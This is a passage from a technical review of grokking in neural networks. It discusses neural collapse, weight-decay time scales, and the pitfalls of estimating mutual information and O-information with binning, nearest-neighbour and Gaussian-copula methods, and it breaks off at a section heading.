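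Sakamoto and Sato's explanation of the delay depends on this difference. A network fits its training data once it places the training samples on the correct sides of the class boundaries. The samples in each class may still be widely spread at that point, and unseen samples may be spread widely enough to cross the boundaries. With further training, the training samples of each class contract. If the unseen samples contract with them, the population variance falls and test accuracy rises.

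To justify that last step, Sakamoto and Sato prove a bound on the gap between the two variances. The bound shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of training samples per class, and grows with the size of the network's weights. However, it is too loose to be useful for their main experiment, which had about 100 training images per class. With the constants in their proof, the bound is above 100, although neither variance can exceed 1. The result gives a reason to expect closer agreement with more data and smaller weights, but whether unseen samples contract in a particular network still has to be measured.

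### How weight decay sets the time scale

Once a network fits its labels, all training samples of a class produce nearly the same output. Their representations can still differ in directions that the last layer ignores. These differences disappear when the last two weight matrices are balanced, which means that

$$W_L^\top W_L \approx W_{L-1}W_{L-1}^\top,$$

where W_L is the last layer's matrix and W_{L−1} the one before it. The earlier matrix then produces almost no variation in directions that the last layer ignores, so nearly equal outputs imply nearly equal representations.

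Ordinary gradient steps hardly change the imbalance between the two matrices, while weight decay steadily reduces it. For a learning rate η and weight decay λ, this gives two time scales:

$$\tau_1 \sim \frac{1}{\eta}\log\frac{1}{\epsilon_1}, \qquad \tau_2 \sim \frac{1}{\lambda\eta}\log\frac{1}{\epsilon_2}.$$

The training loss falls below ε₁ by time τ₁, and the training variance is at most on the order of ε₁ + ε₂ by time τ₂. Only τ₂ depends on weight decay. At a learning rate of 0.001, the factor 1/(λη) is 100,000 steps for a weight decay of 0.01 and about 3,300 steps for 0.3.

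The theorem allows a long delay but doesn't prove that one must occur, because τ₂ is only an upper bound on when the variance falls. The theorem also assumes plain gradient descent, squared error, a smooth activation function and a first layer at least as wide as the number of training samples, but the main experiment used AdamW, ReLU and a first hidden layer of 200 neurons for 1,000 images. Sakamoto and Sato note that some of these assumptions matter only for reaching a low training loss, not for the collapse that follows.

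### Experiments on images and text

For the main experiment, Sakamoto and Sato trained a fully connected network with three hidden layers on 1,000 MNIST images. They used the setup from *Omnigrok*, with initial weights eight times their usual size, and trained for 300,000 steps with five random seeds. At every weight decay setting, the training variance fell when test accuracy rose, well after the network had fitted its training data. Stronger weight decay made both changes happen earlier.

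They also measured how far individual images were from the boundary between two digits, at a weight decay of 0.01. Early on, the training images of 0 and 1 were well separated. The unseen images had moved towards the correct side on average, but were so spread out that many were still on the wrong side. After 100,000 steps both sets had become concentrated, and test accuracy was 88%. This is direct evidence that contraction extends to unseen images, but it covers only two moments in training and a few pairs of digits. The curves for the whole of training show the variance only for training images. Plotting it for test images would have been a simple and more convincing check.

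The theory has mixed support from other networks:

| Network and data | Delayed jump | Training variance |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | yes | falls as test accuracy rises |
| Convolutional, MNIST | no | falls as test accuracy rises |
| One-layer vision transformer, MNIST | no | does not follow test accuracy |
| One-layer transformer, three text tasks | no | peaks during fitting, then falls |

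The convolutional network's representations were already concentrated when it first fitted the training data. The theory predicts no delay in this case, and there was none. In the vision transformer, test accuracy instead followed the ratio of within-class variance to the variance between class means. Contraction helps little while the class means are still close together. On two of the three text tasks, test accuracy improved gradually during the late fall in variance.

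To estimate superfluous information, Sakamoto and Sato compressed the inputs and the representations to four dimensions each and applied a nearest-neighbour estimator. The estimates fell late in training, but they fell earlier when weight decay was stronger. At weight decays of 0.1 and 0.3, they fell slightly later than the variance. Some estimates were negative, which the true quantity cannot be, so the trend is more trustworthy than the values. A separate kernel-based measure of dependence followed the variance more closely. Sakamoto and Sato found a similar late decline in ResNet-18, a standard image network, trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images.

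They left out modular arithmetic, arguing that its ordered outputs make it closer to regression than classification. This is not very convincing, since the usual set-up represents numbers as abstract symbols without any order. The theory therefore remains untested on the task for which grokking is best understood.

In *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, Prakash and Martin (2025) also trained a fully connected network on 1,000 MNIST images. Very late in training, its test accuracy collapsed while its training accuracy stayed perfect. If the training representations remain tightly clustered during such a collapse, the training variance would not reveal it, which is another reason to be careful about measuring only training samples.

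### A collapse measure that falls during memorization

Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, did study modular arithmetic. They trained a two-layer transformer on half the table for a million steps, with a weight decay of 1, and averaged the results over three seeds. Their measure of collapse, neural collapse clustering (NCC), compares the spread of the training samples within each class with the distance between class means:

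$$\mathrm{NCC} = \sum_{c\neq c'} \frac{S_c + S_{c'}}{2\,\lVert \mu_c-\mu_{c'}\rVert^2}.$$

Here μ_c is the mean representation of the training samples in class c, and S_c is the sum of the squared distances between those samples' representations and μ_c. NCC was already falling while the network was memorizing, and it dropped sharply when test accuracy began to rise.

Relative flatness, their other measure, remained high during memorization and dropped only near the jump. It describes how sharply the loss curves around the current weights, adjusted for the size of those weights, and despite its name a low value means a flat solution. In the form that Han and colleagues compute for the last layer, a sample with representation φ contributes

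$$\lVert W\rVert^2\,\lVert\phi\rVert^2\,\Big(1-\sum_c p_c^2\Big),$$

where W is the last layer's weight matrix and p_c is the probability that the network gives to class c. The measure therefore also falls when the network becomes more confident. Raising the leading probability from 0.9 to 0.99, with the remainder on one other class, reduces the last factor from 0.18 to about 0.02. A drop near the jump could come from confidence, smaller weights or both. Since relative flatness changed alongside generalization, "never before" it, the measure detects the jump without forecasting it.

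Han and colleagues also intervened on both properties. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a reward for high NCC. NCC rose throughout most of training, but validation accuracy stayed at about 78%, the same as without the reward. This is good evidence that a network can generalize without tight, well-separated clusters. However, the classifier was fairly weak. With data augmentation, which raised accuracy to 94%, the same reward no longer made NCC rise.

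Rewarding sharp solutions lowered validation accuracy to about 60%, and it recovered to about 78% after they removed the reward. However, they raised the learning rate and introduced weight decay at the same time, and either could have contributed to the recovery. With a reward one-tenth as strong, the solution remained sharp but accuracy was only slightly below normal. That fits poorly with the title's claim that flatness is necessary, though elsewhere they call it "potentially necessary".

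### Whether the two results conflict

The early fall in NCC does not contradict Sakamoto and Sato's theorems, because NCC describes training samples and the theorems connect accuracy and information to the population variance. Training samples can form tighter clusters while unseen samples are still scattered. Han and colleagues similarly say that collapse means little unless the training representations are representative of the whole data distribution. By their estimate, this representativeness began to improve when validation accuracy began to rise.

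The distinction between the two versions doesn't explain why the timing differs between the experiments, though, since both groups plotted measures computed on training samples. Sakamoto and Sato attribute the difference to the denominator of NCC. Fitting the training data pushes the class means apart, which lowers NCC even if no class contracts. If the distance between two means grows from 0.2 to 1 and the spread within the classes stays the same, their term in NCC falls by a factor of 25.

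This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by calculating their variance on modular addition or NCC on MNIST. In their vision transformer, the ratio followed test accuracy more closely than the variance alone did, so the variance is not always the better indicator. The two studies also differ in task and architecture, so the denominator may not be the only reason for the different timing.

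The denominator also limits what the CIFAR-10 intervention can show about contraction, because a network can raise NCC by bringing class means closer together without increasing the spread within classes. Even a large spread is compatible with the error bound, so contraction is sufficient for good accuracy under certain conditions but not necessary.

The remaining disagreement is about whether collapse causes generalization. Sakamoto and Sato describe the fall in variance as "actually responsible" for generalization in grokking, while Han and colleagues regard collapse as more of a by-product of training. One could test this by preventing the within-class variance from falling in a network that would otherwise grok, and checking whether test accuracy still jumps. Modular addition would suit this experiment because its table contains every possible input, so the population variance can be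 calculated exactly.

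## Estimating the measures in networks with hundreds of neurons

A within-class variance can be calculated directly from a network's activations. Entropy and mutual information also require a probability distribution, and the raw activations of a trained network rarely provide one that gives useful values. Researchers therefore group the activations into bins, add noise to them or assume a shape for their distribution. Each choice affects the result, and for O-information it can even decide the sign. (Tan and Huang avoided the problem with matrix mutual information, which needs no distribution but is a different quantity.)

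### Information that is infinite or constant

In a deterministic network, a hidden layer T is a function of the input X, which makes the mutual information I(X;T) problematic even before it is estimated. For strictly increasing activation functions such as tanh, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) show in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that I(X;T) is infinite if the input varies continuously, because T records X to unlimited precision. If the input comes from a finite list, almost any weights give each input its own activations, so I(X;T) equals the entropy of the input, which training cannot change.

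Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby nevertheless reported a late fall in this quantity in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017). They divided the range of each neuron's output into 30 equal bins and counted how often each combination of bins occurred over 4,096 equally likely inputs. The true value was 12 bits throughout. When Goldfeld and colleagues repeated the calculation with other bin widths, the curves changed with the width and approached 12 bits as the bins shrank. Binned information falls when the activations for different inputs move close enough to share a bin. It therefore measures clustering, which is a real change in the network's geometry but not a loss of information.

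O-information has the same problem in a more extreme form, because the same numbers can be extremely synergistic or extremely redundant depending on whether we regard them as continuous. Suppose X and Y are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and Z = X + Y. X and Y have no mutual information, but once Z is known, each determines the other exactly, so Ω is minus infinity. Now draw 9,409 such triples and treat this list as the whole population. No value of X, Y or Z occurs twice, so each variable alone identifies the entry in the list. The three variables are then equivalent to three copies of the entry's number, and Ω is log₂ 9,409, or +13.20 bits.

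The hidden neurons in modular addition resemble the finite list. In the network of Clauw and colleagues, almost any weights give a neuron a different sum for each of the 9,409 pairs, so a single neuron's value before the ReLU determines the pair at every stage of training. For ten neurons, the exact Ω is therefore 8 × 13.20 = 105.6 bits at every checkpoint. The ReLU removes some of this information, but the average of a cluster of neurons still differs between almost any two pairs that each activate at least one neuron in the cluster. The measured changes in Ω during training therefore depend heavily on how researchers smooth the data.

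For smoothing, Goldfeld and colleagues add Gaussian noise to every hidden neuron, during both training and measurement. The noise level can determine whether the mutual information rises or falls during training. They show this with a single tanh neuron and four input values, −3, −1, 1 and 3, of which only 3 belongs to the second class. With little noise, the mutual information is roughly the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outputs, and it falls in two steps late in training as the outputs for the first three inputs merge. With more noise, these three outputs are indistinguishable from the start, and the mutual information rises as the two classes separate.

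The network's performance doesn't determine the right noise level either. On MNIST, networks made about 50 errors on the validation images both without noise and with noise of standard deviation 0.1. Sakamoto and Sato's bound on superfluous information requires a similar choice of noise level σ.

*Information Bottleneck* (2021) proposes training quantized networks, in which each neuron can take only a few values. The bins are then part of the network, and the entropies are exact. This would work well for small groups of neurons in modular addition, where the complete table gives the exact frequency of every combination. Quantization helps less with a whole layer. In an image classifier, Goldfeld and colleagues found that even with two bins per neuron, nearly every one of 10,000 images had its own pattern in the hidden layers, so the binned entropy hardly changed during training.

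### How much information a sample can establish

Even when the true value is finite, a sample can establish only a limited amount of mutual information. McAllester and Stratos, in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018), consider any procedure that takes N samples and returns a number that is, with at least 99% probability, no larger than the true mutual information, whatever the distribution. They prove that this number will almost always be at most

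$$2\ln N + 5$$

in natural-logarithm units. The reason resembles the birthday problem. If someone draws N values and sees no repeats, the variable may have infinitely many possible values, or only somewhat more than N². The sample cannot distinguish these cases, so a safe lower bound has to allow for the smaller one, whose entropy is only about 2 ln N.

For the 9,409 pairs of addition modulo 97, the limit is about 34 bits. A variable determined by the pair can have at most 13.20 bits of entropy, so the theorem does not restrict the estimates there. In a larger network, establishing 100 bits of mutual information would take more than 90 trillion samples. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) derives a similar limit of ln N and concludes that the required sample size grows exponentially with the mutual information.

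The theorem applies only to guarantees that hold for every distribution. An estimator that assumes a Gaussian distribution can return much larger values from the same sample, but how far those values can be trusted depends on how close the data are to Gaussian.

Goldfeld and colleagues tested an estimator that makes no such assumption on a network with 12 inputs and hidden layers of at most ten neurons. The estimator uses the exact distribution of the added noise, which makes estimation easier. Their theorem required 4 billion samples to guarantee an error below about 0.8 nats, but in practice 4 million were enough, and adding more did not change the results. The worst-case requirement grows exponentially with the number of neurons in the layer, so applying this approach directly to 250 neurons is infeasible.

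### Binning and its bias

Binning is the simplest estimator. The analyst divides each neuron's range into K intervals, replaces each activation with the number of its interval, and uses the frequency of each combination of intervals as its probability. The number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of variables. Ten variables with 30 intervals each have about 590 trillion, so a few thousand inputs leave almost all of them empty.

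The placement of the intervals also matters. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020), a review, shows that intervals wider than the spacing between clusters can push the estimate close to zero. ReLU activations have no upper limit, so there is no natural range to divide into intervals. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) adjusts the intervals to the observed activations. Fixed intervals consistently showed less compression than adaptive ones on the same ReLU network.

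*Bias in O-Information Estimation* (Gehlen, Li and colleagues, 2024) measures how binning distorts Ω for three variables. The test cases are simulated independent variables, copies, and a modular sum with its two inputs, for which the true Ω is known. A limited sample misses rare combinations of values, which makes the estimated entropies too low. The error is largest for the joint entropy of all three variables, because it has the most possible combinations. This entropy has a plus sign in the formula for Ω, so the estimate of Ω is too low and independent variables appear synergistic.

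The error can be large. With 10,000 samples and 50 bins, the estimated Ω of three independent variables averaged −3.11 bits, when the true value is 0 and the lowest possible value is −5.64. Averaging over repeated simulations doesn't help, because the standard deviation of the estimates never exceeded 0.08 bits. Copies also appear too synergistic, but only when there are fewer samples than bins. The modular sum appears less synergistic than it is.

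If every combination of K bins occurs in the data, the approximate bias that Gehlen and colleagues derive for a triple simplifies to

$$-\frac{(K-1)^3}{2N\ln 2} \text{ bits}.$$

With ten bins and the roughly 3,760 training pairs that Clauw and colleagues used, the bias is −0.14 bits. Using the complete table of pairs removes it, because the frequencies are then the exact probabilities. For other data, the correction removes only part of the bias. With 1,684 samples and ten bins, it moved the average for independent variables from −0.377 to −0.142 bits. Gehlen and colleagues still recommend comparing real results with simulated independent variables.

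They also applied the method to health data from 1,684 people in Finland. Of the 20 most synergistic triples, 90% contained a ratio of other measured quantities, such as the share of triglycerides among lipids. A ratio depends jointly on the numbers used to calculate it, so this synergy comes from arithmetic and has no medical meaning. Hidden neurons are sums of their inputs, so a group of them can also be synergistic just because of arithmetic. After they removed the ratios and other composite variables, the bias correction left the top five triples unchanged but replaced 14 of the top 50. The ranking of groups by Ω is therefore more trustworthy than the values of Ω.

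### Distances to the nearest neighbours

The nearest-neighbour estimator of Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger needs no bins. For each of N samples, it finds the distance ε to the k-th nearest neighbour in the joint space of X and Y, where the distance between two samples is the larger of their differences in X and in Y. It then counts how many other samples are closer than ε in X alone (n_X) and in Y alone (n_Y). In natural-logarithm units, the estimate is

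$$I(X;Y) \approx \psi(k)+\psi(N)-\big\langle \psi(n_X+1)+\psi(n_Y+1)\big\rangle,$$

where the angle brackets denote an average over all samples. The digamma function ψ is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. If X and Y are strongly related, samples that are close in X are also close in Y, so the two counts are small and the estimate is high. If they are independent, many samples are close in only one of the two, and the estimate is near zero.

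*Transfer entropy and O-information to detect grokking in tensor network multi-class classification* derives the formula by assuming that the probability density is roughly constant within the distance ε. A deterministic relation violates this assumption because all the samples lie on a curve or surface. The counts can't be smaller than k − 1, so the estimate can't exceed ψ(N) − ψ(k). For four neighbours and 9,409 samples, this maximum is about 11.4 bits. When the true value is infinite, the estimate therefore depends mainly on the number of samples.

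The assumption also becomes less plausible as the number of variables grows, because the nearest samples are farther away. Some of Sakamoto and Sato's estimates were negative even in four dimensions. Three class scores are a more suitable case, but the Bari group estimates the mutual information of two scores and their conditional mutual information separately, each with its own counts, so the errors may not cancel. As a result, their estimate of Ω varies with the order of the scores.

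### The Gaussian copula

Clauw and colleagues used the Gaussian-copula estimator that Ince, Giordano and colleagues (2016), in *A statistical framework for neuroimaging data analysis based on mutual information*, developed for brain recordings. A copula is the part of a joint distribution that remains after removing the shapes of the individual variables. The estimator first ranks a variable's values across the samples and divides each rank by N + 1, which spreads the values evenly between 0 and 1. It then replaces each result by the point of the standard normal distribution with that cumulative probability. After doing this for every variable, it computes their correlation matrix R and applies the formula for the entropy of Gaussian variables:

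$$H(X_1,\dots,X_n)=\tfrac12\log_2\!\big[(2\pi e)^n\,|R|\big],$$

where |R| is the determinant of R. It is 1 if all the correlations are zero and 0 if one variable is an exact weighted sum of the others. When we put these entropies into the definition of Ω, the factors of 2πe cancel and leave

$$\Omega=\tfrac12\Big[(n-2)\log_2|R|-\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log_2|R_{-j}|\Big],$$

where R₋ⱼ is the correlation matrix without variable j. For three variables, |R₋ⱼ| is simply 1 minus the square of the correlation between the other two.

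For example, suppose X and Y are uncorrelated and each has a correlation of 0.6 with Z. The determinant of the full matrix is 1 − 0.36 − 0.36 = 0.28, and the three smaller determinants are 1, 0.64 and 0.64. The same calculation gives the other rows below.

| Variables | Three correlations | Determinant of R | Gaussian Ω (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z related to X and Y, which are unrelated | 0, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.28 | −0.27 |
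| All three related | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.352 | +0.21 |
| a, b and (a + b) mod 97 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last row shows a serious problem for research on grokking. Any two of a, b and (a + b) mod 97 are independent, so their correlations remain zero after the rank transformation. The estimator returns 0 where the exact value is −6.60 bits. More samples do not help, because the true correlations are zero.

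The estimator can still detect synergy when two unrelated variables both contribute to a third, as in the first row. Suppose one neuron encodes cos(wa) and another cos(wb). If a third encodes cos(wa) + cos(wb), it is correlated with both, and Ω is strongly negative. But a network can add two waves without having learned anything about modular addition. It needs cos(w(a + b)) for its answer. If the third neuron encodes that instead, it is uncorrelated with either of the others, so Ω is 0 and the estimator misses the synergy.

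The formula also shows that a Gaussian Ω combines the pairwise correlations and measures no higher-order dependence beyond them. Clauw and colleagues introduce their measure as a way to capture collective interactions that pairwise measures cannot quantify, but in their experiment the 45 correlations between ten transformed cluster variables determine every value of Ω at a checkpoint.

According to *Tracing the Flow of Perceptual Features in an Algorithmic Brain Network*, the Gaussian copula has the highest entropy of any parametric model that fits the same means and covariances. This makes the estimate of mutual information between two variables conservative, but not necessarily the estimate of Ω, because Ω is a difference between two such quantities and either could be too low.

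### When the variables are nearly collinear

The Gaussian Ω behaves in an unexpected way when the variables are almost exact weighted sums of one another. Suppose each of n variables is a different combination of the same k signals, where k is smaller than n, plus a little independent noise of variance ε. For small ε, the determinants give

$$\Omega \approx \text{constant} - \Big(k-\frac n2\Big)\log_2\frac1\varepsilon.$$

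As the noise decreases, Ω becomes very negative if k is more than half of n and very positive if k is less than half. For example, two signals and their sum (n = 3, k = 2) are synergistic, while three copies of one signal (n = 3, k = 1) are redundant.

In a search over groups of different sizes, the most synergistic group therefore has k + 1 members, just enough for one to be a combination of the others. Clauw and colleagues interpret a growing synergistic subset as a growing sub-network. If their cluster variables were nearly collinear, the growth could instead mean that the layer contained more independent signals. The eigenvalues of the correlation matrix would show how close to collinear the variables were, but the study does not report them.

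### From 250 neurons to the extremes of 968 groups

A layer of 250 neurons contains 2,573,000 groups of three and about 159 million groups of four. Clauw and colleagues wanted to examine larger groups too, so they reduced the layer to ten clusters. Clustering was probably unnecessary for groups of three, since a computer can evaluate the Gaussian formula for all of them fairly quickly.

Clustering removes much of the redundancy that the study is meant to measure, so the reported curve describes only the redundancy that remains between clusters. If 30 neurons become identical during training, they end up in the same cluster, and their average counts as one variable. The measured redundancy can then stay the same even though the layer has become much more redundant.

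Clustering can also separate neurons that have the same information. By default, the software that Clauw and colleagues used compares neurons by the Euclidean distance between their activations. If one neuron's activations are always ten times another's, the two are perfectly correlated but far apart, so they may end up in different clusters and appear highly redundant. Weight decay changes the size of activations, which could move neurons between clusters even if their information stays the same. The researchers probably repeated the clustering at each checkpoint, in which case the ten variables also changed during training.

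Taking the lowest and highest Ω biases the lowest downward and the highest upward. Of the 1,013 groups in the search, 968 have three or more members. If their estimates had independent normal errors and the same true value, the highest estimate would be about 3.2 standard deviations too high, and the lowest would be too low by the same amount. The real effect is smaller because the groups overlap. With 3,760 samples, the random error in a correlation is only about 0.016, so this bias is probably minor unless some determinants are close to zero. In that case, small errors in the correlations cause large errors in the logarithms of the determinants.

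Clauw and colleagues also rescaled their curves, which hides the sign of Ω. The curves therefore can't show whether Ω changes sign during the generalization jump, as Riedl and Rosas predict.

### Zeros and dead neurons

Separating a joint distribution into individual distributions and a unique copula requires continuous variables, as *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* explains. ReLU activations don't meet this condition, because many inputs can produce exactly 0. If the software ranks these tied inputs by their order in the data set, it assigns different values to identical activations.

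A dead neuron, which is 0 for every input, is the extreme case. If ties are broken by sample order, its ranks are the positions of the samples in the data set. If the samples are sorted by a and then by b, the dead neuron appears to encode the value of a almost perfectly. Two dead neurons would receive identical ranks, which makes the determinant zero and Ω infinite or undefined. If the software instead gives tied values their average rank, a dead neuron has no variance and its correlations are undefined.

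Averaging over clusters reduces the number of zeros, and clustering would put all dead neurons together because their activations are identical. A layer in which most neurons had died could still cause problems. This is most likely at weight decays of 10 and 50, where the weights shrink extremely fast. The low synergy of those networks is part of the evidence that an early peak predicts grokking, so it matters how many of their neurons were active, which Clauw and colleagues don't report.

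### Controls that would help

One useful control is to shuffle each cluster's activations across the inputs, independently of the other clusters, and repeat the search. Shuffling preserves each variable's distribution but removes the dependence between variables, so any remaining synergy or redundancy comes from the estimator and the search. Shuffling the neurons before clustering would also test the clustering step. Gehlen and colleagues avoided permutation tests because repeating them for every triple in a large data set takes a lot of computation, but they would take little here, with 1,013 groups and a closed formula.

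An untrained network is a stricter comparison, because its neurons already depend on one another through the two numbers they all receive. If its extremes of Ω are similar to those of a trained network, the extremes are weak evidence of learning. Ideally, one would measure many untrained networks with the same initial scale as the trained ones, since Clauw and colleagues varied that scale.

Recomputing the curves on random halves of the inputs would show how much they depend on the sample, and reporting their spread across the five training seeds would show how much they vary between networks.

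Riedl and Rosas also recommend testing the whole procedure on systems with known answers, including copies, XOR and AND. With the Gaussian copula, the XOR test would have given 0 instead of −1 bit, showing before any network was trained that the estimator misses this interaction. They also advise reporting the total correlation next to Ω and comparing groups with random groups of the same size.

### Options for larger networks

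For the Gaussian estimator, computing Ω for a whole layer is not the bottleneck. The determinants without one variable can all be obtained from the inverse of R, so the formula becomes

$$\Omega=-\log_2|R|-\tfrac12\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log_2\,(R^{-1})_{jj},$$

where (R⁻¹)ⱼⱼ is the j-th diagonal entry of the inverse. A single inversion of a 250 × 250 matrix is enough. Removing one neuron at a time and recording the change in Ω would give a value for every neuron, with no clusters and no search. Riedl and Rosas recommend such local values for large systems.

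The correlation matrix has to be invertible, though. For addition modulo 97, the 250 sums before the ReLU vary in at most 192 dimensions, 96 for a and 96 for b, so their linear correlation matrix is singular. The ReLU and the rank transformation normally break this exact dependence, but the resulting matrix could still be nearly singular.

Software can speed up the search. Riedl and Rosas list the libraries HOI and THOI, which both compute Ω and the total correlation. THOI, which Laouen Belloli and colleagues released in 2025, evaluates many groups of variables at once but accepts only continuous ones. Faster evaluation helps when measuring all the triples or quadruples in a layer of 250 neurons, but the layer's 2²⁵⁰ subsets are still too many to evaluate.

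In 2024, Bounoua and colleagues proposed a way to estimate Ω without the Gaussian assumption. They train a neural network to learn the score, the direction in which the probability density of slightly noisy data rises fastest, and compute Ω from it. In principle, this could detect the synergy in a modular sum, which the Gaussian copula misses. But it would require training an additional network, and the result for a deterministic layer would still depend on the amount of noise. No published study seems to have used this method on grokking.

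Exact partial information decomposition is still limited to about five sources. One version that Riedl and Rosas describe defines synergy as the most information about the target that a variable can provide while being independent of each individual source. For an AND gate with two fair inputs, the best such variable is whether the inputs differ, which provides 0.311 of the output's 0.811 bits of entropy. In general, finding the best variable requires a search over the joint states of the sources, and the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of sources.

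For larger systems, Riedl and Rosas list four shortcuts. Researchers can calculate only the parts of the decomposition that interest them. They can use a reduced decomposition whose number of terms grows in proportion to the number of sources, although in the version Riedl and Rosas describe, each term still requires a calculation over all joint states. They can also decompose many small groups and combine the results, or use a summary such as Ω. In 2025, Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues introduced another kind of summary, Shannon invariants. These depend only on entropies, so researchers don't have to choose a definition of redundancy, but they still have to estimate the entropies.

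Researchers have applied the approach of combining small groups to the largest networks so far. Riedl and Rosas describe a study by Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues of language models including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. The team represented each attention head, a component that moves information between words, by the size of its output at each word. They decomposed the information in every pair of heads and ranked the heads by synergy and redundancy. Synergy was concentrated in the middle layers of trained models, but not of untrained ones. Disabling synergistic heads harmed performance on complex tasks more than disabling redundant ones.

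This study includes an untrained baseline and compares synergistic with redundant components, two controls that the grokking experiment lacks. However, it measures only pairs of heads, so it can't detect synergy that requires three or more. It also reduces each head to the size of its output, which discards most of what the head computes. For modular addition, a better first step would be to calculate Ω for all triples of individual neurons on the complete table, with a few bins per neuron. This would have no sampling error and could detect a modular sum. Repeating the calculation with different numbers of bins would show which changes during training depend on the binning.

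## Whether generalization comes with more synergy or more redundancy

The two studies that apply O-information to grokking both report a move towards redundancy while test accuracy rises. In October 2026, Riedl and Rosas predicted the opposite, that redundancy should dominate while a network memorizes and synergy should abruptly take over at the generalization jump.

### What the two studies found at the jump

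Clauw and colleagues measured hidden neurons in modular addition. *Transfer entropy and O-information to detect grokking in tensor network multi-class classification* measured the scores for three classes of images.

| | Hidden neurons | Class scores |
|---|---|---|
| Before the jump | synergy rises to a peak | Ω strongly negative (synergy) |
| As test accuracy rises | synergy falls, redundancy rises | Ω turns positive (redundancy) |
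| Networks that failed to generalize | synergy stays lower or drops quickly | Ω stays negative |

The last row is where they conflict. Among hidden neurons, low synergy accompanied failure, while among class scores it was lasting synergy that did.

The agreement in the middle row is also weak evidence. With only two possible directions, two studies would agree half the time by chance, and the Bari group's network improved on test images without the long plateau that defines grokking.

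### The argument from flat gradients

Riedl and Rosas base their conjecture on the gradient, which determines how training changes each weight. If one input feature has information about the label, or several features share it, a network can reduce its error by using a single feature, and the gradient points that way from the first step. When the information is synergistic, no feature helps until the network combines it with the others, so the gradient is flat until the optimizer finds weights that combine them. Training should therefore favour redundant representations at first, and synergistic ones should appear only later.

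The clearest case is sparse parity, the XOR of k relevant bits out of n. If the bits are written as +1 and −1, the label y is the product of the relevant bits. Suppose y = x₁x₂x₃ and a network has found the first two bits. Their product x₁x₂ equals the label only when x₃ = +1, which is half the time, so it does no better than guessing. Barak and colleagues give the general rule for a set S of relevant bits and a guessed set S′:

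$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\,y\prod_{i\in S'}x_i\Big]=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } S'=S,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

No proper subset of the relevant bits provides any information about the label, but all of them together determine it, so the single bit of label information is purely synergistic.

However, the gradient for such a task is usually small rather than zero. Consider a single ReLU neuron, and suppose training increases the correlation between its output and the label. The push on weight i is

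$$g_i=\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\,x_i\,\mathbf{1}(w\cdot x>0)\big],$$

where the last factor is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 otherwise. With five bits, y = x₁x₂ and equal positive weights, the push is +0.1875 for each relevant bit and −0.0625 for each irrelevant one. No single bit has any mutual information with the label, yet the first step already strengthens the right weights and weakens the others. This works because the neuron's activity depends on all five bits at once.

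Barak and colleagues call such a difference a Fourier gap, and it drives the hidden progress they found. In their experiments, networks needed at most a constant times n^(αk) steps, where α is another small constant, so larger problems can still have very long plateaus. The time to success depended mostly on the initial weights and little on which samples were used in training, which is further evidence against a random search.

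A fully synergistic task doesn't always produce a plateau followed by abrupt learning either. In two of the set-ups, which used networks with 100 or 1,000 neurons and a polynomial activation function, the error on parity fell steadily from the start.

### Memorization needs synergy too

Most of the parity experiments used new random strings at every step, so the networks had no fixed training set to memorize. The flat gradient explains why their error stayed high for so long. In grokking, though, training accuracy is already perfect during the plateau, so the conjecture must also explain why memorization should be redundant.

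Modular addition shows why this is a problem. Suppose the training set contains 40% of the addition table for p = 97. Each value of a then occurs in about 39 pairs (a, b), all with different sums. Knowing a or b alone narrows the sum from 97 possibilities to about 39, which provides about 1.3 bits. Together, a and b determine the sum and provide about 6.6 bits. Under partial information decomposition, synergy therefore exceeds redundancy by about 6.6 − 1.3 − 1.3 = 4 bits.

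Even a network that only memorizes these pairs therefore has to combine a and b. Its hidden neurons might still represent the pairs more redundantly than synergistically, but this doesn't follow from the argument about gradients, which concerns the relation between inputs and labels.

### The proposed test

Riedl and Rosas propose tracking the Ω of a hidden representation throughout training. They would consider the conjecture confirmed if Ω changes from positive to negative during the jump in test accuracy and penalizing Ω delays the jump. They would consider it refuted if Ω changes smoothly with training accuracy.

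Requiring the flip to occur within the jump is a strength, because many quantities change before the jump, and an earlier change may help little in predicting when grokking will occur. In Sivasankar's experiments with neurons that share a dominant frequency, the interval between the earlier change and grokking varied more across runs than the time of grokking itself in eight of the nine tasks.

But the criteria leave out several plausible results. Ω could change sign well before the jump, change abruptly without changing sign, or go from negative to positive. The last should count against the conjecture. The test also uses one value of Ω for a whole representation, while the guidelines in the same paper recommend separate values for each unit. Since the sign of Ω can depend on how coarsely researchers read the activations, they would have to choose the estimator beforehand.

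To suppress synergy, the penalty must discourage negative values of Ω, but almost any extra term in the training objective can slow learning. Riedl and Rosas predict more specifically that suppressing higher-order dependence delays or prevents generalization while leaving memorization intact. One could test this by checking whether training accuracy rises as fast as it does without the penalty while test accuracy lags. A second penalty of similar strength that discourages positive values of Ω would be a useful control, because by their account it should not cause the same delay.

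Dropout gives some reason to doubt this prediction. Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2022), in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, found that dropout increases redundancy and makes networks much more resistant to the later removal of neurons. Practitioners use dropout because it often improves generalization, so more redundancy need not be harmful. This doesn't refute the conjecture, since dropout has other effects and may behave differently on tasks that produce grokking.

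There are reasonable arguments for both directions. Proca and colleagues note that synergy offers more capacity because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Redundancy protects a network when individual neurons fail. Neither property directly determines how well the network handles new inputs.

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a test of the conjecture. Sparse parity with a small training set would be a good first test, since Barak and colleagues observed grokking there and the task's synergy is known exactly. Clauw and colleagues also proposed the task as a future benchmark.

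### How well the 2024 study fits

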